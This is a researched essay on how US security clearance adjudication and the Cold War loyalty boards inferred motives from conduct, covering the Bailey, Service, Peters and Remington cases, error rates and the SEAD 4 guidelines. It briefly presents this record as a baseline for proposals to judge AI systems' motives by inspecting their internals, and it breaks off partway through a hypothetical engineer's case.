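# Judging Loyalty from Conduct: Security Clearances, Loyalty Boards and the Baseline for Inspecting AI Motives

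## What it means to judge loyalty from conduct

A security clearance is an official finding that a person may have access to classified information. The United States government makes this finding about soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors, and must do so before it knows whether they will keep its secrets. Because it cannot observe their motives, it examines their conduct: debts, friendships, relatives abroad, past offences, and how they answer questions about these matters.

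The finding concerns only eligibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that a clearance alone does not give its holder access to classified material; the holder also needs a post that calls for it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances across the government, seems to have published its last exact count in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible, about 1.4 million of them at Top Secret, the highest of the three levels. Only 2,949,756 had access. The rest were people who might need it at short notice, such as those supporting the military.

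In December 2024 David Cattler, then head of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), put the number of clearance holders at "roughly four million" (Government Executive, 2025). A more precise figure would be hard to trust. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population that seven agencies had sent to ODNI for one quarter of 2024. It found that 14 were inaccurate and another 10 were incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). ODNI asks each agency to enter its number of clearance holders in two separate fields, which should match, but at five of the seven agencies they didn't.

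### How a case moves

A case starts with a questionnaire on which the applicant lists homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Filling it out typically takes three to ten days. Agencies have used the same forms for over thirty years. DCSA began testing a replacement in April 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which runs the government's vetting reforms.

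The next step is the background investigation, which gathers records, interviews and the applicant's own answers. DCSA carries out about 95 percent of the government's investigations, and about two dozen other agencies, including several intelligence services, also conduct them. In the spring of 2026, a DCSA investigation took an average of 82 days for the tier that includes Top Secret and 57 days for the tier that includes Secret.

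The investigator only collects information. An official called an adjudicator, usually at the agency that employs the person, reads the finished file and makes the decision. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* describes the job as making "an affirmative determination that the individual is an acceptable security risk". Thirteen published guidelines, on subjects such as finances, foreign influence and drug use, list the facts that raise a concern and those that reduce it. If another agency has already cleared the person, the adjudicator may accept that finding instead of starting again.

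An applicant can contest a refusal. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which covers contractors' employees, the department issues a written Statement of Reasons, and the applicant may answer it and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The law firm Tully Rinckey, which represents clearance holders, writes in *The Origins of SEAD-4* that once the government has declared a concern, the individual must clear their name.

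Real cases are less orderly than this sequence, because most people start work before anyone has finished judging them. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the share at about 80 percent across all kinds of vetting, not only for clearances, though only about half of agencies had responded to the latest request for data. These workers start on a preliminary determination, based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks, while the full investigation continues.

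Clearance holders are still checked after a favourable decision. For decades, investigators reinvestigated each holder at set intervals. At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering those periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert security staff when something turns up. These alerts can also need investigating, and during that same quarter the number awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000.

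### From a fact to a refusal

An agency observes a person's conduct, infers a trait or motive from it, and predicts how the person will handle secrets. It then grants or refuses access based on that prediction. A fact that stands in for an unobservable motive in this way is called a proxy, and debt is one of the most familiar examples.

Suppose that a translator applies for a clearance and her credit report shows 30,000 dollars in unpaid bills. The observation may simply be wrong. The debts may belong to someone with a similar name, or she may have paid them last month. (It may be wrong the other way, too: money that she owes to a cousin or a bookmaker will not appear in a credit report at all.)

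If the debts are real, the agency still has to decide what they show about her. An adjudicator might attribute them to carelessness or greed when in fact her husband fell ill and the insurer refused to pay. The credit report would show the same 30,000 dollars in each case.

Even if the unflattering reading is correct and she is hopeless with money, it doesn't follow that she will sell documents. Plenty of people ignore bills for years and would be appalled at the idea.

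Even a sound forecast doesn't settle the decision. She may be slightly more likely than her colleagues to be tempted, but whether that justifies refusing her depends on what she would see in the post, how badly the agency needs her language skills, and whether a supervisor could monitor her finances. If the agency refuses her because it treats any raised risk as disqualifying, its mistake is in its policy rather than its assessment of her.

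Each failure needs its own remedy. Better records improve the observation but not the forecast. Interviewing her may reveal why she owes the money without showing whether people who owe money for that reason betray anyone.

The need to infer motive from conduct is also why the clearance record is relevant to AI. Some people propose trusting AI systems with delegated power partly because engineers can examine a system's internals, whereas no investigator can examine an official's mind. If that examination works, engineers could come closer to observing a system's motives, where a security officer has to guess at an official's. The clearance record shows how accurate those guesses have been, which is the baseline the examination has to improve on.

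### Loyalty, reliability and vulnerability

Whether we can trust someone with the country's secrets depends on three largely separate things: her loyalty, her reliability and her vulnerability. She is loyal if she wants to keep the secrets. She is reliable if she has the habits and self-control to follow rules, tell the truth and stay sober. She is vulnerable if someone could bribe, blackmail or frighten her into doing something she would not otherwise choose to do.

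Loyalty, reliability and vulnerability to coercion can occur in any combination. A patriot may drink and talk too much. A careful and devoted official may have a brother in a foreign prison whose jailers know where she works. A committed spy has good reason to pay his bills on time and file his travel reports. The instructions on the clearance questionnaire, at least in the unofficial copy in HonorFirst's *Understanding The Investigative Process*, list "vulnerability to exploitation or coercion" separately from conduct suggesting that a person is not "reliable, trustworthy, or loyal".

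The translator's debts might suggest that she is unreliable, because she ignores obligations, or vulnerable, because she needs cash, but they are very weak evidence about her allegiance. This is typical of what clearance files contain. The Defense Department's research centre on personnel security studied the reasons for revoked clearances in 2002. According to Tully Rinckey's summary, the most common reason was personal conduct, which includes lying and refusing to follow security rules, followed by alcohol, drugs, crime and money. Cases about allegiance or foreign ties were rare. Their rarity is equally consistent with few clearance holders being disloyal and with a process that detects drunkenness much more easily than disloyalty.

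Legally, a loyalty case is about whether a person is disloyal, while a security-risk case is about whether a person, loyal or not, might endanger secrets. Security risk is much easier to establish and, on paper, a milder accusation.

American rules have moved from judging loyalty towards judging conduct. President Truman's Executive Order 9835 created a loyalty programme for federal employees in 1947, with its own review boards. In 1953 President Eisenhower replaced it with Executive Order 10450, which added reliability, trustworthiness and character to the investigation and required that a person's employment be "clearly consistent with the interest of national security". He issued standards for contractors' employees in 1960. The Defense Department produced its first written adjudicative guidelines, nine in all, in March 1981. President Clinton ordered uniform standards for the whole executive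 branch in 1995, and common guidelines followed in 1997, according to Department of Energy rules. Officials revised them in 2005. The present guidelines, Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), followed eight years of study. The Director of National Intelligence signed the directive on 10 December 2016, according to ClearanceJobs (2017), and it took effect on 8 June 2017.

### Prediction and verdict

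An agency can refuse someone based on a prediction about what they are likely to do or a verdict on what they have already done. A 2009 paper that the US intelligence director's office commissioned gives the contrasting examples of past espionage and living with someone who might exert pressure.

An agency can refuse a clearance to a man who once spied for a foreign power without believing that he would do it again. He may be old, sorry, and of no interest to any foreign service, but what he did is reason enough, and most people would think it odd to demand evidence about reoffending rates among retired spies. A woman who shares a flat with someone who might pressure her for information has done nothing wrong. Only a prediction about her future conduct can justify refusing her, and if that prediction is unreliable, the agency has no grounds to refuse her.

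Verdicts and predictions call for different evidence. To overturn a verdict, the applicant has to show that the act never happened or that it does not deserve the penalty. A prediction is unfounded if people in her situation give away secrets no more often than anyone else. She can also make it no longer apply by changing her situation, for instance by moving out.

Most of the facts in a clearance file fall between the cases of the former spy and the woman with the flatmate. Past drug use is an offence and perhaps also a sign of future carelessness, so an agency can change its justification for counting it. If research showed that drug use ten years ago predicts nothing, an adjudicator could still answer that the applicant broke the law. The official wording doesn't settle whether past conduct matters as wrongdoing or as a predictor. The guidelines have used the phrase "acceptable security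 risk", which implies prediction, since at least the version printed in the Federal Register (2006). Yet the factors that DCSA tells adjudicators to weigh include the seriousness of the conduct, the person's age at the time and whether they took part willingly, which are roughly what a judge considers when passing sentence. The same list includes "the likelihood of continuation or recurrence". It also includes motivation, which serves both purposes, since a motive can make an act more blameworthy and more likely to happen again.

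### Two kinds of error

A clearance decision can produce a false positive, in which the agency judges a loyal person to be a risk, or a false negative, in which it judges a disloyal person to be safe. As in testing, "positive" means finding what one was looking for, so a positive result is bad news for the applicant. These terms fit loyalty cases best. In a security-risk case, the official with the imprisoned brother may be perfectly loyal and still be a danger, so refusing her is hard on her but not clearly a mistake.

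Agencies discover false negatives more often than false positives. When someone catches a spy who was cleared, sometimes decades later, an inquiry searches the file for what everyone missed. A loyal person who was refused clearance can never show that they would have kept the secrets, so the error leaves almost no trace. Agencies therefore learn a good deal from the spies they cleared and very little from the loyal people they refused, which ought to make them stricter over time. The need for staff pushes them the other way, and the first of the Performance Accountability Council's four official goals for its reforms is "Get People to Work Faster".

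Nobody in government seems to track either error systematically. ODNI's stated aim for vetting is a trusted workforce, which GAO judged too broad a goal for comparing planned results with actual ones. ODNI officials told GAO that, apart from timeliness, they do not use the data they collect to assess progress towards their goals.

How much any single warning sign should count also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of people examined who are spies. When that share is tiny, even a careful test will mostly accuse the wrong people, because the small fraction of loyal people it wrongly flags will outnumber the spies. The base rate among clearance holders is very low, as far as anyone can tell, but the exact figure is unknown because only spies who have been discovered can be counted.

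The base rate also depends on the question. Officials who will mishandle a document or hide a debt from their employer must be far more common than officials who will pass secrets to a foreign government. The translator's unpaid bills could be fair evidence that she will do something of the first kind and still leave it very unlikely that she will pass secrets.

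## How the Cold War loyalty boards decided cases

Security clearance cases today are rarely about allegiance. But for about six years after 1947, the United States government tried to determine the loyalty of all its civilian employees, including postal workers, typists and others who never handled secrets. Small boards of officials decided each case, often without knowing who had accused the employee.

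President Truman began the programme with some reluctance. According to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*, he feared for the civil liberties of government workers, but Attorney General Tom Clark and other advisers urged him to go ahead, and the Republicans won control of Congress in the 1946 midterm elections for the first time since 1931. The encyclopaedia entry *Loyalty-Security Programs* describes his aim as forestalling harsher action by Congress. He signed Executive Order 9835 on 21 March 1947.

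### From a name check to the Loyalty Review Board

Under *Executive Order 9835* (1947), as reproduced by Teaching American History, each agency first sent the names of all its current employees to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which compared them with its records of people against whom it held substantial evidence of disloyalty. New recruits went through a wider search that also covered the files of military intelligence, the House Committee on Un-American Activities, local police, schools and former employers.

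Most cases ended there. Unfavourable information could lead to a full field investigation, in which agents interviewed people who knew the employee. The Civil Service Commission, which ran federal hiring, later put the cost of one at about 230 dollars, compared with about 5 dollars for a check of files and written inquiries that turned up nothing. These figures come from *Security Requirements for Government Employment*, a report that James Lay (1954) circulated to the National Security Council as its executive secretary.

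If the file still looked bad, the agency sent the employee a written notice of the charges, which had to be as specific as, in the agency's own judgment, "security considerations permit". The employee could reply in writing and ask for a hearing before the agency's loyalty board, which had at least three members, all from the agency. He could bring a lawyer, witnesses and sworn statements. If the board recommended his removal, he could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the Loyalty Review Board, a central body within the Civil Service Commission that gave the agency an advisory opinion. The agency could suspend him at any point during this process.

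An accused employee had no right to learn who had informed on him. The FBI could withhold informants' names even from the employing agency, provided it gave the agency enough information about them to evaluate their claims and stated in writing that secrecy was essential.

### What counted as evidence

A board could recommend removal if, "on all the evidence, reasonable grounds exist for belief" that the employee was disloyal. The order contained no definition of disloyalty. It did list six kinds of conduct that a board might consider:

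- sabotage or espionage, attempts at either, or knowingly associating with spies or saboteurs
- treason or sedition, or advocating them
- advocating revolution, or force to change the constitutional form of government
- deliberately disclosing confidential government information in circumstances that might indicate disloyalty
- acting so as to serve another government's interests in preference to those of the United States
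- membership in, affiliation with or "sympathetic association" with any group that the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive, or as favouring violence or unconstitutional change

Most of this conduct was a crime or close to one, and a board would seldom have seen it, since the government could prosecute a spy if it had proof. The clause about groups was much easier to apply. It could cover an employee who had never joined a group, because it included "sympathetic association."

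The Attorney General's list was therefore very important. He drew it up alone and gave the organisations no notice or hearing before naming them. The Veterans Administration sent its staff a circular, *Employee Loyalty Program*, that consolidated his letters of November 1947 and May 1948. The first heading was "Totalitarian", and the first names under it were Japanese, including the Black Dragon Society and a martial arts society. Three of the listed organisations sued, and in *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951) the U.S. Supreme Court allowed them to pursue their challenge. The historian Stanley Kutler notes in *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450* (1986) that the justices questioned how the Attorney General had compiled the list but did not stop the government using it.

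In a November 1947 statement to the Loyalty Review Board, Truman said membership in a listed group was "simply one piece of evidence which may or may not be helpful" (Truman Library, 1947). He denied that anyone who had ever belonged to such a group would lose their job, as some critics assumed. He also promised that "rumor, gossip, or suspicion" would not be enough to dismiss anyone.

### Dorothy Bailey

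Dorothy Bailey trained staff for the United States Employment Service, and Time reported her salary as 8,000 dollars a year. She started working for the government in 1939 and lost her job to staff cuts in 1947. She returned in the spring of 1948, on condition that an investigation in the next eighteen months did not disqualify her.

On 31 July 1948 a regional loyalty board sent Dorothy Bailey a list of questions, which the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950). The board told her that the Civil Service Commission had received information that she was or had been a member of the Communist Party, had attended its meetings and had often associated with known members. The Commission had also been told that she had belonged to two groups on the Attorney General's list, the American League for Peace and Democracy and the Washington Committee for Democratic Action. The board gave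 no dates or places and named no informants.

Bailey admitted under oath that she had briefly belonged to the League but denied everything else. She also said that she had attended one Communist meeting in 1932, as a student at Bryn Mawr College, for a seminar on the platforms of the various parties. The pastor of her Methodist church and three officials from her own agency testified for her at the hearing, and nobody testified against her. On 1 November the regional board found reasonable grounds to believe her disloyal, told her agency to remove her and barred her from civil service examinations for three years.

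She appealed to the Loyalty Review Board with sworn statements from about seventy people. She showed that she favoured the Marshall Plan of American aid to Europe, which the Communist Party opposed. In 1940, while the Soviet Union had a pact with Nazi Germany, she had criticised the Soviet position and supported aid to Germany's enemies. She had also urged her union's officers to sign declarations that they were not communists.

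The evidence against her was in FBI reports that she never saw, though a member of the Review Board read out parts of them. One informant said she had been in the party as early as 1935. Another inferred her membership from the company she had kept for seven or eight years. Her lawyers asked whether any of the informants had been active in her union, which had factional quarrels. Seth Richardson, the Board's chairman, answered that he hadn't "the slightest knowledge as to who they were", and that the FBI had certified five or six of them as "experienced and entirely reliable".

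So the Board could weigh only the FBI's opinion of the informants. If one of them was a union rival with a grudge, neither Bailey nor the Board could find out. She could not offer an alibi because nobody had told her the dates of the alleged conduct. In February 1949 the Board upheld the finding against her.

At her first hearing a board member had asked whether she had ever written to the Red Cross about "the segregation of blood", its practice of keeping blood from Black and white donors apart. She did not recall doing so. He asked for her own view, and she replied, "I have no personal opinion." He presumably asked because the Communist Party campaigned against segregation, but objecting to segregated blood was almost useless as evidence of communism. Suppose there were 2,000 communists among two million employees, all of them objected to segregated blood, and so did one in ten of the other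 employees. Then about one in a hundred objectors would be a communist.

Her case was not unusual in this respect. The appeal judge Henry Edgerton collected examples from other hearings, most of them from an article by Robert Cushman, a professor of government at Cornell. Boards had asked employees whether they read a good many books, why they owned records by the Black singer Paul Robeson, and whether they ever entertained Black people at home. One woman's accusers cited the money she had collected for Russian war relief during the siege of Stalingrad, although the Soviet Union was then an American ally and she had also collected for Britain and France.

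Bailey sued, and in March 1950 she lost in the federal appeals court in Washington by two votes to one. Judge Barrett Prettyman, writing for the majority, conceded that she was "not given a trial in any sense of the word" but thought the Constitution did not entitle her to one. He reasoned that a government job was not her property, and that the President, who answers for the loyalty of his subordinates, could dismiss any of them he lacked confidence in. Courts had refused to second-guess dismissals for bribery and other disgraceful conduct, and he saw no reason to treat suspected disloyalty more leniently. He also thought that if she won, the President would have to choose between keeping people he reasonably suspected and exposing the informants who had helped detect them. He held that by "all the evidence" Truman had meant all the information available to the boards, sworn or not.

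Edgerton dissented in *Bailey v. Richardson*. He agreed that the government could keep its informants secret, but thought it then had to clear the employee or drop the case. The two judges disagreed most over whether dismissal for disloyalty was a punishment. Prettyman held that the three-year bar was a punishment, and struck it down, but that the dismissal was not. Edgerton thought the distinction meaningless, since nobody would hire a person whom the government had publicly called disloyal. He also pointed out that Bailey had no access to state secrets, and that nobody had suggested how a disloyal staff trainer might endanger the country.

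In section one's terms, Prettyman treated the decision as a prediction, on which an employer may act with little proof, and Edgerton treated it as a verdict. Edgerton seems to have been right. The board had made a finding about what Bailey was, without finding that she was likely to do anything in particular. Edgerton wrote that the public "hardly distinguishes" such a finding from treason.

The U.S. Supreme Court left the question open in *Bailey v. Richardson* (1951). Clark, who had joined the Court by then, took no part in the case, and the other eight justices divided equally, which let the lower court's ruling stand.

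### From grounds for belief to reasonable doubt

Two days before that tie, on 28 April 1951, Truman changed the standard. *Executive Order 10241* (1951) allowed the government to remove an employee if, on all the evidence, there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved". Kutler attributes the change to critics who alleged widespread subversion and wanted stricter measures.

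The two wordings give the benefit of the doubt to opposite sides. If a board thought an employee had a nine in ten chance of being loyal, it would struggle under the 1947 wording to say that it had grounds to believe her disloyal. Under the 1951 wording, the remaining one chance in ten is arguably a reasonable doubt, and she would lose her job. Reasonable doubt, which protects the accused in a criminal trial, was enough here to dismiss an employee. Kutler concludes that the change in effect moved the burden of proof to the employee.

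It is hard to say how much difference this change made. Prettyman had already read the law as letting the President remove anyone of whose loyalty he was "not completely convinced", and some boards may have decided cases that way from the start, but not all did. In November 1950 the Loyalty Review Board considered the case of a postal employee whose department's board and the Postmaster General had both ruled against him. According to the court in *Jason v. Summerfield, Postmaster General*, the Review Board applied the 1947 standard, found no reasonable grounds to believe him disloyal and recommended that he get his job back. After the change, the Review Board's staff began telling agencies to reopen cases they had settled in the employee's favour.

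### One record, opposite findings

In 1945 the FBI arrested John Stewart Service, a diplomat and China specialist, in an investigation of the magazine *Amerasia*. He had lent its editor copies of his own reports from China. A grand jury declined to indict him. The loyalty boards therefore knew most of the facts, which fitted the order's clause on disclosing government information. They had to decide whether the circumstances indicated disloyalty or poor judgement.

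The State Department's own board repeatedly decided in Service's favour, and the senior official who reviewed its findings approved them. The Loyalty Review Board then took up the case although no one had appealed, held its own hearing and found reasonable doubt about his loyalty. In December 1951 Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed Service the day he received the Board's advice. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court found that Acheson had acted solely on the Board's finding and made no independent judgement of the record. The Court overturned the dismissal because Acheson had broken his department's regulations, and did not decide whether Service was loyal.

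Service's case alone doesn't show why the boards disagreed, since the standard changed while it was moving through the system. A second case helps to separate the change of standard from the change of judges. John Peters was a professor of medicine at Yale who advised the Public Health Service on research grants for four to ten days a year. He had no access to classified material. The U.S. Supreme Court set out his history in *Peters v. Hobby* (1955):

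| Date | Who decided | Standard | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Agency board | Reasonable grounds | Cleared |
| May 1952 | Agency board | Reasonable doubt | Cleared |
| May 1953 | Loyalty Review Board | Reasonable doubt | Doubt as to loyalty |

In 1952 the agency board heard Peters and eighteen witnesses in his favour. It also had statements from about forty other people and secret reports from informants. A year later the Review Board had that record and heard Peters again, with five witnesses, all on his side. A former president of Yale and a federal judge testified for him at both hearings. Both boards applied the same standard, and the reversal seems to have come from different people reading the file.

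The Review Board had given itself this power through a regulation that let it call up any case, including those that employees had won. By June 1953 it had called up 58 cases with favourable findings, a small fraction of the files it audited, more than 5,000 in 1952 alone. It reversed the finding in 20 of the 58 cases, 12 of them in the final year. In the others, it upheld the finding or the employee resigned before the hearing. In December 1948 it had also told agencies that, for uniformity, they had to follow its recommendations in all cases, although Truman's order made the recommendations advisory.

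The Supreme Court ruled that the Board had no authority to overturn clearances, and ordered the Civil Service Commission to strike the finding against Peters from its records. Chief Justice Earl Warren thought the limit mattered because it left the first judgement to colleagues who knew the employee, rather than to political appointees who might bend to "the pressures of heated public opinion". The justices avoided the question of secret informants until later cases.

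Some of the 20 reversals may have corrected mistakes, but nothing happened afterwards to show whether the agency boards or the Review Board had judged better. Peters, for example, stopped advising on grants, and that could not show which board was right about him.

### William Remington

In 1948 Elizabeth Bentley, who had carried documents for Soviet intelligence before she went to the FBI, publicly named William Remington, an economist at the Commerce Department, as one of her sources. His agency suspended him. Seven months later the Loyalty Review Board cleared him, and he returned to work with back pay. The journalist James Wechsler, in *The Remington Loyalty Case*, called the decision the vindication of a wronged man and described Bentley's testimony as "uncorroborated and undocumented".

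In May 1950 a federal grand jury investigating espionage called Remington as a witness. A trial jury later convicted him of perjury for denying that he had been a member of the Communist Party, but the appeals court unanimously reversed the verdict in 1951 because, Time reported, the trial judge had been "vague and indefinite" about what membership meant. Prosecutors then indicted him for lying at his first trial. Time's *Remington Convicted* reports that the second jury found he had lied when he denied passing secret information to Bentley and knowing of a Young Communist League chapter at Dartmouth, his college. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Remington* (1953), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 1954.

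If the second jury was right, the Review Board had returned a Soviet source to his job. Passing documents to a spy was the sort of act that Truman's order listed first. Much of the case still depended on Bentley's word, and a man who had helped her during the war was not necessarily still helping anyone in 1949. Even so, this is the clearest false negative among the programme's well-known cases.

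The Board cleared Remington the same winter it rejected Bailey's appeal. A named person had accused him of specific acts, and he could attack her credibility and point to the lack of documents. Bailey could not identify her accusers or test their claims. The accusation against Remington may have been easier to defeat because it was specific. If so, the procedure favoured vague accusations over detailed ones, the reverse of what an accurate test would do.

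### From loyalty to security risk

Eisenhower thought Truman's programme was too lax and, by Kutler's account, complained of its "complacency" towards security risks, among whom officials counted alcoholics and gay employees. His Executive Order 10450, of April 1953, made security the main concern and ended the Loyalty Review Board's role in new cases. According to the transcript in DocsTeach's *Executive Order*, the order also extended to every department a 1950 law that had let the heads of certain agencies summarily suspend and dismiss people on national security grounds. Officials now suspended suspects immediately and without pay.

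The Civil Service Commission called this a "drastic reorientation", and its 1954 report shows that agencies could not agree on what a security decision was. It was unclear, for example, whether the government had removed a security risk when a Veterans Administration hospital dismissed a kitchen helper for bad conduct, or when the National Zoo dismissed an animal attendant. The Commission told agencies to report all such cases as actions under the order, and asked the Attorney General for an opinion. It also warned that if these cases counted, the government would keep removing large numbers of security risks every year, and people would ask why it had hired them.

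Between late May and the end of December 1953, agencies reported 2,486 departures under the order. Only 492 of these "security risks", about one in five, had anything on file that bore on allegiance, under the headings for subversion, espionage and the like. Criminal convictions appeared in 636 files, "sex perversion" in 207, and other unfavourable information in 1,455. Some files fell under several headings.

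The programme still considered loyalty. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the order treated doubt about an employee's loyalty as a danger to national security, whatever the person's job. The Court held that the 1950 law allowed summary dismissal only from posts that could affect national security, and that the government had to use its ordinary procedures for everyone else.

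### How many people lost their jobs

The most commonly cited figures are about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations between 1947 and 1956. Kutler gives them, as does the Truman Library, quoting a volume edited by the historian Richard Kirkendall that puts the number of people screened at more than five million. Because the figures combine Truman's loyalty programme with the first years of Eisenhower's security programme, they are a poor guide to how many people the government judged disloyal.

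Truman's programme on its own produced far fewer dismissals. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reports an early tally that Clark announced while he was still Attorney General. The government had found 2,110,521 employees loyal, and 6,344 had needed further investigation by the FBI. Of these, 883 resigned before a hearing and 44 turned out only to share a name with a suspect. Loyalty boards had acted on 1,092 cases and judged 59 people disloyal, about one in every 36,000 employees checked. Accounts that give only a few hundred dismissals are plausible if they count only removals under Truman's order.

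The pace rose sharply in 1953, when the grounds widened:

| Source | Period and programme | Dismissed | Resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's tally, in Time | First years of Truman's order | 59 judged disloyal | 883 |
| Civil Service Commission, in Lay | May to December 1953, Eisenhower's order, all grounds | 1,086 | 1,400 |
| Kutler; Truman Library | 1947 to 1956, both orders | about 2,700 | about 12,000 |

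The Commission's 1953 count was incomplete because many defence installations had not yet reported. *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, cites a later count of 8,008 "security risks" who had left federal jobs, with 5,912 of those cases classed as unrelated to loyalty. The total of 8,008 probably includes resignations, which would explain why it exceeds the 2,700 dismissals.

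Resignations are the least reliable part of these totals. Some people left because they could not face a hearing or afford a lawyer, and others may have had something to hide. For 1953 the Commission counted anyone who resigned with unfavourable information on file, whether or not the agency had brought charges, so a clerk who left for a better-paid job could be counted without knowing she had been under suspicion. Hearings were also rare by then, and only 33 of the 1,086 dismissals in 1953 followed one.

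These totals exclude people whom the government suspended and later took back, like Remington, and everyone outside the civil service. The Defense Department ran programmes for the armed forces and for contractors' employees, the Atomic Energy Commission also had one for contractors' employees, and the Coast Guard screened merchant seamen.

### Who found the spies

The programme's defenders were right that Soviet agents had worked in the American government. Prettyman described infiltration as "a recognized technique for the overthrow of government", and by 1950 he had good reason to. Bentley had named dozens of sources, many of them officials. A jury had convicted Alger Hiss, once a senior State Department official, of perjury for denying accusations made by Whittaker Chambers, another former Soviet courier. Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, had given documents to a Soviet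 contact. Juries convicted her twice, but appeals courts set the verdicts aside because of how the FBI had gathered its evidence.

The boards exposed none of these people. Former couriers identified Hiss and Remington. Coplon worked at the Justice Department, whose head drew up the list of subversive groups, yet she "had escaped the program's net", as Kutler puts it. She was caught through Venona, a project American army codebreakers had begun in 1943 to decrypt telegrams between Moscow and its missions in the United States. By the end of 1948 the decrypts pointed the FBI to a woman at the Justice Department, and agents followed Coplon until they arrested her with her Soviet contact in March 1949.

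The name check could hardly have found her. It compared employees with people the FBI already suspected, so a spy with no file appeared loyal. It was good at finding people who had openly joined groups like the League for Peace and Democracy in the 1930s, but a competent intelligence service would steer its agents away from such groups.

Kutler reports that in 1954 the Civil Service Commission acknowledged that its investigations had found no communists or fellow travellers. That admission leaves out many loyalty cases, because the Commission handed those that raised loyalty questions to the FBI, 1,615 of them in the last seven months of 1953. Still, no public record shows a loyalty board exposing a working spy.

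Defenders can reply that the programme deterred recruits and drove some agents to resign quietly, and nobody can disprove this from the totals. A stronger defence is that the boards may have had few agents left to find. Historians of Soviet espionage generally hold that Moscow shut down most of its Washington networks after Bentley went to the FBI in late 1945. But if few agents remained, the case for examining two million people is also weaker.

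The FBI could not use the cables at a hearing, or even in court, without revealing that the Americans had broken the code. It kept them secret, and the government did not publish them until 1995. The boards therefore decided their cases without the government's best evidence.

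## The whole-person standard in security clearances

Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 stayed in force until President Obama revoked it on 17 January 2017, but the test for a clearance had changed in 1995. Under the 1953 order, an agency looked for facts that raised doubts about a person and, if it found none, treated the person as fit. President Clinton's 1995 order requires evidence that "affirmatively indicates" ten qualities, among them loyalty, honesty, discretion and sound judgement. In a later review, ODNI pointed out that an agency can directly verify only one of the ten, United States citizenship. It has to infer the other nine from conduct.

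Adjudicators make that inference using a common set of guidelines, currently Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints. The directive binds every executive agency that decides on clearances. It does not cover members of Congress, federal judges appointed by the President, or the President, who has more power over the country's secrets than anyone else.

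### What Directive 4 requires

An adjudicator may grant a clearance only if the evidence shows that doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States". Any doubt counts against the applicant. Truman's 1951 standard required the doubt to be reasonable, so the present rule is harsher on paper.

Adjudicators cannot apply the directive's rule on doubt literally, because nobody can be free of all doubt about a stranger. The directive also describes the aim as finding that someone is an "acceptable security risk", which implies that everyone carries some risk. In practice, "doubt" has to mean the doubt that remains after the adjudicator has weighed all the evidence, and the directive does not define how much is too much.

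Under the whole-person standard, the adjudicator weighs all available, reliable information about the person, past and present, favourable and unfavourable, and reaches what the directive calls "an overall common sense judgment".

Adjudicators organise the evidence under thirteen guidelines. Four deal with competing ties: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference (acting as though one put another country first) and outside activities. Another four cover alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and sexual behaviour. The remaining five cover finances, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, use of computer systems, and "personal conduct", which is mostly about dishonesty and rule-breaking.

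Every guideline states a concern, then lists disqualifying conditions, which are facts that "could raise a security concern and may be disqualifying", and finally mitigating conditions, which are facts that could reduce the concern. The guideline on allegiance covers the subject that the loyalty boards struggled with. According to its opening statement, "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative signs. One disqualifying condition is association or sympathy with people who advocate overthrowing the government by force, which is close to the "sympathetic association" of Truman's order. But the mitigating conditions include brief involvement out of curiosity or academic interest, which would describe the one Communist meeting that Dorothy Bailey admitted attending, for a college seminar.

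When adjudicators assess how much a piece of conduct matters, they consider nine factors:

- the nature, extent and seriousness of the conduct
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in
- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- how far they took part voluntarily
- whether they have since reformed or changed in some lasting way
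- their motivation
- the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation or duress
- the likelihood that the conduct will continue or recur

The factors have no weights or order of priority. They include motivation, even though agencies look at conduct because they cannot observe motives. The adjudicator must decide why the person acted as they did, usually relying mainly on the applicant's own account. An investigator can test parts of that account, for example by using a hospital bill to confirm that a debt followed an illness. The motive for a past act is therefore often easier to check than future intentions.

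If a concern is too slight for a refusal, the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning about future incidents. If it is serious but the agency can manage the risk, the adjudicator can recommend approval with an exception, which formally records that some concern remains. Concerns under a single guideline can be enough for a refusal. An agency may also stop investigating once it has reliable and significant disqualifying information, "notwithstanding the whole-person concept". Congress added a few fixed bars in the Bond Amendment, which, for example, prevents agencies from clearing current users of illegal drugs.

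ODNI does not appear to have amended the directive in 2025 or 2026, and the guide for applicants from RAND, a research institute, refers readers to the 2017 text. The recent changes concern how agencies gather information. Smith (2026), in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*, reports that contractors' employees under continuous vetting must now update their questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level.

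The directive may not have changed clearance decisions much. When the Department of Energy adopted it in place of the earlier guidelines, the department skipped public comment partly because it did not expect the new text to lead to different outcomes.

### One applicant, two decisions

Suppose a defence contractor wants to hire an engineer for work that requires a Top Secret clearance. She came to the United States at 19 and is now 41. She has been a citizen for 14 years and lives in Ohio with her American husband and their two children. Her widowed father and her brother still live in the country where she was born, whose intelligence service often tries to recruit Americans. Her brother teaches at a state university there.

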